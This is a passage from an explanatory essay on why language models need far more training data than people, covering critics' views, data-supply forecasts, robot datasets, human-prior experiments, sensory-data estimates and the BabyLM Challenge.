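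The critics differ most on whether the deficit limits what AI can do. Patel thinks it matters little for common office tasks, because companies can train models on them in advance. He expects it to matter in jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, including software engineering, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Sutskever expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", but thought they could still bring in enormous revenue. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was five to 20 years away.

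### Two opposite conclusions from a shared premise

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, both believe current systems lack something fundamental that the brain has. They also think scaling up language models will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can. But Byrnes expects the missing piece to make AI suddenly dangerous, while Bouchard sees its absence as a reason to think AGI is far off.

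In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there must be a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to discover. He regards the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out random. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and the same basic design has enabled humans to develop farming, science and rockets. He guesses that once researchers find this core, they could train a human-level system from scratch on one gaming graphics card. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take no more than 30 person-years of research, which would leave governments little time to react.

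Byrnes's argument relies more on what the brain can do, and how little computation it needs, than on counts of words or hours. He says many of his estimates rest on his opinions about how the brain computes. The brain's existence shows that a better learner is possible, but it doesn't show how hard one would be to find, or that it would run on a single graphics card.

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000. The main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. By Bouchard's count, after learning from recorded human games, it played against itself for 60,000 years to reach the top league. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. The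 60,000 years may be too high, since AlphaStar's published training speeds imply about 13,000, but even that is more than 500 times the professional's 23 years.

Bouchard then argues that more data can't make up for such slow learning. For many skills, there is little data to collect. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons. Bouchard also argues that because the world keeps changing, a system that needs thousands of times more examples than a person will always be behind. The argument about scarce data is weakest where a computer can check answers and generate new practice problems.

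Bouchard also claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field, but there were already counterexamples. Two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025, had used language models to propose programs and automatic checkers to score them. FunSearch found new constructions for an open problem in combinatorics, and AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain matrices in fewer steps than any known method. These results show that such systems can make discoveries even if the models learn inefficiently, which makes it harder to argue that the data gap sets a firm limit on what AI can do.

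The size of the data gap can't settle the dispute between Byrnes and Bouchard, because it gives no indication of how long the missing discovery will take. Their dates even overlap. Byrnes suggests that AGI is "probably" five to 25 years away, while Bouchard, in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, considers it very unlikely within five to ten years and sees no way to estimate beyond that. Both also doubt that today's AI systems will make the discovery themselves, although Patel describes this as the leading companies' plan.

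Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* considers a version of that plan in which AI systems speed up their own development. Forethought accepts that progress now depends on human experts helping to improve data, and that experts can no longer provide this help once AI is better than they are. It expects the resulting shortage to slow development but not stop it, because AI systems could produce better training data through reinforcement learning and by thinking longer about each problem.

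## The reply that the data is paid for once and used many times

Developers reply to these critics that they collect the data and train the model once, and can then copy it for as many users and tasks as they like. Each child, by contrast, has to learn from a hundred million words of their own. On this view, whether trillions of tokens are too many depends on how much use people get out of the finished model.

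### When a training run pays for itself

Suppose a task needs 10,000 labelled examples from scratch and 100 after pre-training, and each label costs one dollar. Pre-training then saves 9,900 dollars per task. If the run cost 100 million dollars, the number of tasks needed to recover that is

$$K = \frac{C}{p\,(n_{\text{scratch}} - n_{\text{pre}})} = \frac{100{,}000{,}000}{1 \times (10{,}000 - 100)} \approx 10{,}100$$

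where $C$ is the cost of the run, $p$ is the price of a label, and the two $n$ are the numbers of labels needed without and with pre-training. The result changes a lot with the inputs. If clinicians make the labels at 50 dollars each, about 200 tasks are enough. If pre-training only halves the number of labels, as it did for ImageNet once labels were plentiful, it takes 20,000 tasks at a dollar a label.

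The sum leaves out the cost of running the model. If each answer from a large pre-trained model costs a tenth of a cent more than one from a small classifier, ten million answers cost an extra 10,000 dollars, which cancels the saving on that task. Developers also replace their models often, and the cost of each new training run has to be recovered again. But the sum also leaves out the benefit for tasks that nobody would have paid to label 10,000 examples for, which probably include most of what people now ask language models to do.

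Patel uses the same reasoning to argue that the data gap matters little for common office work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who must read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to become a competent developer. Training this person would make no sense, because they could work on only one project at a time. An AI company can spread the same training cost over billions of sessions, and Patel takes the companies' growing revenues as a sign that the investment pays off.

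### How much text is left

A finished model keeps its value even if the supply of new text runs out. But developers have made better models partly by training on more text each time, and they can't do that indefinitely. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

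To make their estimate, Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure raised the median to 510 trillion. They judged that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but that training on the same text repeatedly can be as useful as having up to five times as much text.

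The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives $10 \times 2.4^4 \approx 330$ trillion, which is why the median forecast for using up the stock is 2028. The 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032.

The date also depends on how much text developers use per parameter to make the finished model cheaper to run. If they use five times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, they reach the limit in 2027, and Meta had already used ten times the usual number for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Running costs matter more when a model has more users, so the wide use that justifies the cost of pre-training also gives developers a reason to use up the text sooner.

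The same team has revised its forecasts before. In 2022, it predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the stock fivefold because carefully filtered web pages had proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and by another factor of two to five because models can learn from the same text several times. The latest revision, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* from September 2025, still expects that leading runs could use all public human-written text before 2030, but it does not expect data as a whole to run out by then. Images, video and audio might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, and models can generate training data. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or some 37 trillion a year. To train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to reason, developers turned an estimated tens of millions of human-written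 tokens into trillions of generated ones.

Epoch AI is unsure how much images or model-generated data will help. Models handle images less well than text, and without outside input a model mostly repeats what it has already learned. Generated data is most promising where a program can check the answers, as in software engineering.

Sutskever was more pessimistic when he accepted an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2024. He said that pre-training as we know it "will unquestionably end", since computing power is growing and data is not, "because we have but one internet" (The Star, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, 2024). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives growth rates that support the contrast, with web text growing by about 3% a year and the computation used for pre-training growing fourfold.

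Sutskever also called data "the fossil fuel of AI", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. The comparison fits only partly, because burning coal destroys it, whereas any number of developers can train on the same web page. But developers do run out of text that their models have not yet seen, and they may also lose access to text that still exists. Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, describes a sharp rise in the number of websites that block the programs AI companies use to collect text.

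Even with no new text, developers could keep improving models for a while by making them larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to a hundredfold increase in computation before it levels off. Under the scaling law, it levels off because adding parameters does not reduce the extra loss from limited data. In Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit, that loss is about 0.16 at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and 0.04 at 300 trillion. The second figure is a long extrapolation, so it could be well off.

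### Robots, small languages and laboratories

People wrote the web for their own purposes, and AI developers could then collect it cheaply. No comparable record of robot movements exists. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that a training example usually pairs camera images and the robot's state with the movement that came next. A common way to record these examples is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task such as folding a shirt. Every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, who often can't feel the object being handled, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful. The founders of Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for robots, say in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that they have to create their own datasets for this reason.

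In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) measures both kinds of data in years. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a leading vision-language model, while the largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of data. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, also co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines recorded 22 years of data in four years.

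According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the largest research datasets held a few tens of hours around 2023, and many laboratories then pooled about 2,000 hours in Open X-Embodiment. Companies have since collected much more. Generalist AI used 270,000 hours for *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and half a million for its successor, *GEN-1*. Xiaomi used over 100,000 hours for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. The table converts these figures to years of continuous recording.

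| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest research datasets, about 2023 | a few tens | under 0.01 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 | over 11 |
| Ambi's sorting machines | about 190,000 | 22 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Text and images for a vision-language model | about 880 million | 100,000 |

GEN-1's dataset is still about 1,750 times smaller than Goldberg's figure for text and images, but the model has gained a good deal from it. Generalist AI found with GEN-0 that errors in predicting a robot's next action fell predictably as pre-training data grew, and declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company told The Robot Report that GEN-0 was not good enough for commercial use. GEN-1 reaches success rates of up to 99% on some tasks and needs about one hour of robot data for each new task, according to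 Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026). Its successor learns new tasks from demonstrations of three to 12 seconds, according to Humanoid Guide's *GEN-1.5*.

So the defence can work for robots too, once somebody has paid for the shared data. General competence is further off. Generalist AI says GEN-1 "does not solve all tasks", and Xiaomi's model set a record success rate of 57.6% on RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark, up from 46.6%.

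Cost may decide how far this approach can go. At an assumed 50 dollars an hour for a robot and its operator, half a million hours of recording would cost 25 million dollars, less than the language-model run in the example above. Recording for 100,000 years would cost about 44 billion dollars. Robot developers therefore need either far less data than language models did or a cheaper way to get it.

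Simulation is cheaper, and it works well for walking. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, trained a virtual robot to walk over millions of attempts, then moved the trained model to a physical robot, which could also walk. The company says it simulated years of practice in a few hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on friction and tiny changes of shape. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He also doubts that developers will soon be able to extract precise movements from YouTube's roughly 35,000 years of video. Rhoda AI, a robotics start-up, nevertheless pre-trains on web video and says that this cut the robot data it needs from over 10,000 hours to between eight and ten hours, according to Koetsier's *Rhoda AI*.

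Some kinds of text are scarce too. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, medical data, mathematical text and high-quality code among them. A small language also has few speakers over whom to spread the cost of collecting more. Pre-training on a larger language can help, much as English text helped Hernandez and colleagues' models learn Python, but it can't supply words and facts that appear only in the smaller one.

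In laboratory science, the data often doesn't exist until someone runs the experiment. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on databases of structures that researchers had already determined by experiment. Epoch AI expects that developers will need similar databases for a broader range of molecules. It thinks such specialist data matters most where models can't transfer what they learned elsewhere and where collecting the data takes special skills or equipment.

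### Work that developers can't anticipate

Spreading the cost works only for tasks that come up often enough. If a company prepares a model for a particular task, the training cost per use is

$$\text{cost per use} = \frac{C}{U} + \frac{c}{u}$$

where $C$ is the cost of pre-training, $U$ is the number of times people use the model for anything, $c$ is the cost of preparing it for this task, and $u$ is the number of times the task comes up. With a 100-million-dollar run and a billion uses, pre-training costs ten cents per use. Suppose the task also requires 200 experts at 5,000 dollars each, in line with Patel's argument that every added skill takes hundreds of them. If the task comes up a million times, their work adds one dollar per use. If it comes up ten times, it adds 100,000 dollars. For a problem that nobody foresaw, there was no preparation to pay for, and the model has to manage with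 what it already knows and what it can learn on the spot.

As Patel says, how much work is of this kind is a question about jobs more than about AI. Much of the work of bank tellers and travel agents was predictable enough that companies automated it long before today's models. For less predictable work, a model can look things up, and Epoch AI notes that search tools could reduce the need to train on information available online. But a model that looks up the manual for an unfamiliar machine still has to be able to learn from it.

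### Investors' bets on learning from less data

Investors are now funding attempts to fix the deficit. In October 2026, Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco start-up that aims to train AI with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion. The company was about a year old and had no product, but its valuation had quadrupled since January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both chips and data. The company is also writing software to get more out of Nvidia's chips, so investors are backing more than its work on data.

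Flourish, which is developing brain-inspired AI that uses less energy, has reportedly raised $500 million with backing from Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). These companies have different research plans, and only some of this money is a direct investment in learning from less data.

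Investors can accept a high valuation without expecting success. Someone who thought Flapping Airplanes had a one-in-20 chance of becoming worth 120 billion dollars, and would otherwise be worth nothing, would consider 6 billion a fair price. The possible gain is large because every later training run would benefit. If a better method cut the cost of the 100-million-dollar run to 10 million, the run would pay for itself after about 1,010 tasks instead of 10,100.

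## The reply that people are pre-trained too

People who argue that companies pay for data only once accept that a model needs far more of it than a person. Another reply is that it is unfair to compare the few hours an adult takes to pick up a skill with everything a network has seen since its weights were random, because the adult has already spent decades learning other things.

Samuel Knoche makes this argument in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Like Patel, he uses the example of a teenager learning to drive, which he estimates takes about thirty hours of practice. But the teenager can already judge distances and guess what a pedestrian will do next. In Knoche's words, people "are fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run".

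He argues that counting words is unfair for a similar reason. A child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped, horse-shaped animal already divides the world into animals, objects and actions, and only has to attach the word to something familiar. A model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra". On this view, the hundred million words a child hears are partly labels ($n$), and most of the child's pre-training data ($D$) comes from sight, sound and touch.

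Byrnes, whose views Knoche was criticising, agreed in the comments that thirty hours of practice and a company's whole driving dataset are not comparable. But he pointed out that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. If one existed, he argued, somebody would have used it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

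Knoche answered that such a model might be too big for a car's computer, and conceded that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing game-playing system, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is nearly 600 times as much practice as the teenager gets, though far less than the teenager's total experience. Nobody has run either experiment, so it is unclear how large the gap would be in a fair comparison.

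### A video game without its familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. They changed how the game looked but kept its structure, so the shortest route to the door stayed the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, and they were told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. The table gives the averages for the original and seven altered versions.

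| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
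| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players went to the key first. In the version with misleading appearances, the dangers looked like coins and ice cream, and the ladders looked like fire. Rotating the game by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

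With all the visual cues missing, players explored almost at random, and many said they could win only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment for finishing from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, since it appears to cover only people who finished.

The altered games might just have been harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning agent that started with no knowledge of the world and received an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for such agents. Removing the meaning of objects, hiding objects among decoys or disguising empty space made no significant difference to the agent. It was slower only when similar things no longer looked alike, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed.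 Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image and so is built to treat similar-looking things alike.

These results show that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but they leave most of the gap unexplained. In another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with familiar pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about four million either way. Removing the familiar pictures therefore reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. People still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues struggled to finish the game themselves when they hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys all at once, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. No experiment can remove everything an adult knows, so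 it remains unknown how much of the advantage comes from a better learning algorithm.

A complementary test is to give the machine human assumptions. A reader of Knoche's post cited a system that learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people after its developers programmed in general assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. Another commenter objected that it was not a deep learning system. Someone replied that it still shows how much of human efficiency can come from such assumptions, since a known learning algorithm did nearly as well once it had them. But the developers wrote the assumptions by hand, so the result doesn't show how much data a network would need to learn them.

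Strong priors can also mislead people. In a game with a visible princess and rewards hidden elsewhere, all 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Dubey and colleagues noticed that the most useful visual knowledge tends to appear earliest in infancy. Babies have a basic notion of objects by about two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months. They don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. Some of this knowledge could come from what babies see and touch, and some from evolution.

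### How much data the senses supply

LeCun has argued that a small child takes in more data than a language model. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated in 2024 that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* gives his other assumption, that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. The total is

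$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{7} \approx 1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

He compared this with a language model trained on $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, or $2\times10^{13}$ bytes. By this count, the child has received nearly 60 times as much data. LeCun's later figures, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, are more modest, with both the child's visual data and all the text on the internet at about $10^{14}$ bytes.

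Knoche accepts the general argument but corrects the original figure, which is based on 10 bytes per second for each of two million nerve fibres. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits per second for each fibre. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports averages of 13 and 21 bits per second for two groups of guinea-pig retinal cells, and only two or three for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. Knoche also allows for both eyes seeing much the same scene, and estimates 12 million bits per second, or about 300 terabytes by age 12.

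The amount of data a person receives depends on where it is measured along the path from eye to behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and its optic nerve at most about 100 million. They put the rate for human behaviour at only about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist, for example, produces ten characters per second, and each character of English carries about one bit because the text is so predictable. World-class memorisers of cards and binary digits take in between 5 and 18 bits per second. *The restless brain* gives lower figures for vision, with a million bits per second leaving the retina and 10,000 reaching the main input layer of the visual cortex.

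The table multiplies these rates by the roughly 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12. It compares the totals with 40 trillion tokens, about the largest training set Knoche lists for an open model. At his estimate of four bits per token, that text contains $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits.

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Bits by age 12 | Ratio to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye | 1.6 billion | $3.2\times10^{17}$ | 2,000 |
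| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 estimate | 160 million | $3.2\times10^{16}$ | 200 |
| Optic nerves, Knoche's estimate | 12 million | $2.4\times10^{15}$ | 15 |
| Output of the retina, *The restless brain* | 1 million | $2\times10^{14}$ | 1.3 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | $2\times10^{12}$ | 1/80 |
| Behaviour | 10 | $2\times10^{9}$ | 1/80,000 |

Depending on the row, a child has received 2,000 times as much data as the model or only 1/80,000 as much. Much of the difference comes from redundancy. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to look alike, and so do successive moments, so the eye receives far more bits than are needed to describe the scene. The brain also discards detail irrelevant to what the person is doing.

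The lowest figure is too strict a measure of what a child can learn from. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. Someone typing a letter might still learn something from a conversation in the background, but the typing rate would not include that information.

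Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning adds very little. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even a brain that learned this perfectly would have gained only $\log_2(180/40) \approx 2$ bits. But a learner can need much more data than it retains. It takes over a million tosses to determine reliably whether a coin lands heads 50% or 50.1% of the time, yet the answer is a single bit. We therefore can't infer much from the two bits about how much the kittens had to see.

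In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens between birth and adulthood, far fewer than Knoche estimates. Over Patel's 100,000 hours, 10 billion tokens would be about 28 per second, and 100 billion about 280. Knoche's figure for the optic nerves alone is three million per second at four bits per token. By Patel's estimate, a person would still receive 100 to 1,000 times less data than a model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

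Byrnes adds that anyone who counts a child's visual data should also count the images and video used to train leading models. That would raise the models' totals, although he doesn't estimate by how much.

### People who grow up without sight or hearing

Byrnes observes that blind and deafblind people are about as smart and competent as others, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. If large amounts of visual data explained human intelligence, people born blind should be at a severe disadvantage. Patel makes the same observation about blind and deaf people, and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than his estimate of 200 million. Neither cites test results. In the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern says deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability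 to solve unfamiliar problems.

LeCun answers that other senses can take over. "For blind children, it's touch," he said, according to Brodsky in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. Estimates of how much data the other senses carry differ. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision accounts for more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together for more than 99.5%. Knoche thinks the other senses might roughly double the visual total, in which case a blind child would still receive far more data than a language model.

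Even on Byrnes's figures, a deafblind child may receive a lot of data. Half a per cent of Knoche's total for vision is about $1.2\times10^{13}$ bits, or three trillion tokens at four bits each. That is less than a tenth of the largest training set in the comparison above, but about 30,000 times the number of words a child hears. The example of deafblind people therefore does not show that a small amount of raw data is enough for general intelligence.

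Most of the raw sensory data is unnecessary if a person can lose 99% of it and still reason normally, so LeCun's comparison of totals does little to explain why people learn so well. The senses plausibly overlap, so that a blind child learns by touch that a cup keeps its shape and that a ball rolls, but this means the useful data is much smaller than the total.

The success of blind and deafblind children is weaker evidence against the idea that the kind of data matters. These children still handle objects, move around and find out what their actions do. They also learn through language some of what other people have learned by seeing and hearing. And because they are born with human brains, we can't tell from their success how much is due to experience and how much to evolution.

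Children also choose much of their own data, by exploring and asking questions. Suppose a learner has to find a hidden dividing line among 1,024 positions. A learner who chooses which position to ask about can halve the possibilities each time and find the line in ten questions, while one given random examples would typically need on the order of 1,000. Gwern writes that such active learning could in theory explain the whole gap, but that what children actually choose to look at doesn't seem that informative.

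### What a genome can hold

Evolution might have done some of the learning before a person is born. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves hardly any time for training. Deer mice of different species dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a mother of another species still digs the burrow of its own.

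Innate structure can also make learning faster. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first encounter them, although they still have to learn to tell individuals apart. Zador describes animals as the product of two nested learning processes, evolution across generations and learning within a lifetime. Training a neural network has to replace both processes, so he suggests that "supervised learning" could just as well be called "supervised evolution".

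Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. It has roughly three billion bases at two bits each, which makes about 0.75 gigabytes, not the 3 gigabytes he gives. At 16 bits per weight, the whole genome could store about 375 million weights, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion. Zador similarly calculates that listing the target of each of the brain's $10^{14}$ connections would take about $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits, which is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

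Zador concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring the brain rather than a list of connections. A short rule can specify a large network. For example, "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" works for a grid of any size. He uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on how much information the genome can hold, and suggests this limit may favour general rules that also work in new situations.

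He and his colleagues later tested this idea with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a small "genome" network to generate the weights of a larger one. Given a label for each of two artificial neurons, the small network calculated the strength of the connection between them. For handwritten digits, a genome network with about 2,000 parameters generated a network with 600,000 weights that classified 94% of test images correctly before any training of its own. Ordinary training reached about 98%. With the weights compressed 1,038-fold, accuracy was still 79%.

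So a small genome can encode a useful skill, but the experiment gave only limited evidence that it also makes networks learn faster. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network compressed 92-fold started at 76% accuracy instead of 10%, then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothes somewhat more slowly than a random one. The best evidence of general learning came from transferring only the first two layers of the photograph network to a task with pictures of house numbers. Generating these layers through the genome network worked better than copying them directly, but transferring the last two layers worked worse than starting from random weights.

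Evolution may also have shaped what the brain tries to learn. Patel reports that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers this evolution's more significant contribution. Marblestone thinks the genome specifies loss functions or reward signals, such as pain, curiosity and interest in other people, that direct learning during life. Such signals could take up very little space in the genome. For example, a rule that makes an infant look at faces gives the infant plenty of practice with faces without having to describe any particular one.

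Knoche considers curiosity the best evidence for this view. Agent57, a system with built-in rewards for novelty, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where useful rewards are rare. In Dubey and colleagues' experiment, curiosity helped the agent solve the small game, which a standard agent did not come close to solving in ten million steps. But the curious agent still needed about four million actions, compared with a person's 3,000. According to Knoche, Byrnes also doubts that reward functions explain most of the gap.

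### Which parts of the gap these arguments explain

Earlier experience is much of the reason adults learn games and driving quickly. In Dubey and colleagues' main game, visual knowledge alone made people about 11 times faster. But a lack of earlier experience can't fully explain why models need so much data to learn new professional skills, because a pre-trained model also has a great deal of prior knowledge. If Patel is right that such a model still needs hundreds of experts per skill, it either has the wrong kind of knowledge or uses its knowledge less well than people do.

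The senses could explain part of the gap in language, since they teach children about the things words refer to. The amount of sensory data is a poor explanation, because people manage well without most of it. A better test is to train models on what children hear and see, including video from cameras worn by children.

Evolution can't have supplied the facts in a language model's training data, such as the grammar of Python or the capital of France. It could have supplied a brain structure, some basic expectations about the world, and rules for learning more. The expectations are prior knowledge, so they support the complaint that comparing people with models is unfair. But if people learn from less data because evolution found better learning rules, the critics are right that the brain has a better algorithm, and the remaining question is whether AI developers can find one too.

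## What language models learn from as many words as a child hears

Researchers can test whether language models need more words than children do by training one on 10 to 100 million words, about as many as a child hears, and checking what it can do. If the model matches people on some ability, that ability doesn't require the trillions of further tokens used to train leading models. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the learning method or the text, which leaves out everything a child sees and does.

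### Grammar early, facts late

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa, a masked-prediction model, pre-trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They also tested the standard RoBERTa-Base, pre-trained on about 30 billion words, and versions with random weights.

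In one test, the researchers froze each model and trained a small classifier to recover features such as parts of speech from its representations. According to a curve fitted to the results, fewer than 20 million words were enough for 90% of the attainable improvement. The exception was a task that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores on this task rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words, although the dataset was small and the results were noisy.

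Another test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable English. The model passes if it gives that one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. With 100 million words, the models came within nine percentage points of people, and training on 30 billion words raised the score by only six more points. The models learned agreement, as in "the dogs bark", mostly between 1 million and 10 million words. They needed up to 100 million to learn questions such as "What did you say she bought?", where "what" is the object of the distant verb "bought". Even RoBERTa-Base never mastered some contrasts between quantifiers. For example, "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is fine, but "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is odd.

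Factual knowledge took much more text to learn. When the models had to fill in blanks such as a person's place of birth, most scores grew fastest beyond 100 million words, and many were still rising at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on five SuperGLUE tasks. For most of these, scores improved fastest after the first billion words, with no clear sign of levelling off at 30 billion. Every model had the same labelled examples for a given task, so the gain came from pre-training. The savings in labels therefore seem to depend on far more text than a child hears, although RoBERTa-Base was also trained on news and web pages, unlike the smaller versions.

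Needing more text to learn facts is weak evidence that a language model learns inefficiently. No one can learn a person's birthplace from text that never mentions it, and few children know such facts. Common sense is a fairer comparison because children have it, but they may get much of it from handling objects and watching people.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, teams in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train the best language model they can on roughly as many words as a child hears. The Strict track allows 100 million words, and the Strict-Small track allows 10 million. Teams may use the organisers' collection of texts or choose their own. The 100-million-word collection for 2025 had about 29 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia. Most of the rest was adult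 dialogue.

At first, teams could train on the same text as often as they liked. In 2024, more passes over the text (epochs) brought higher scores, which favoured teams with more computing power. Children also don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times. From 2025, the organisers therefore capped the total number of words used in training, counting repeats, at 100 million for Strict-Small and a billion for the other tracks. A team that uses its full allowance of text can train on it for ten epochs.

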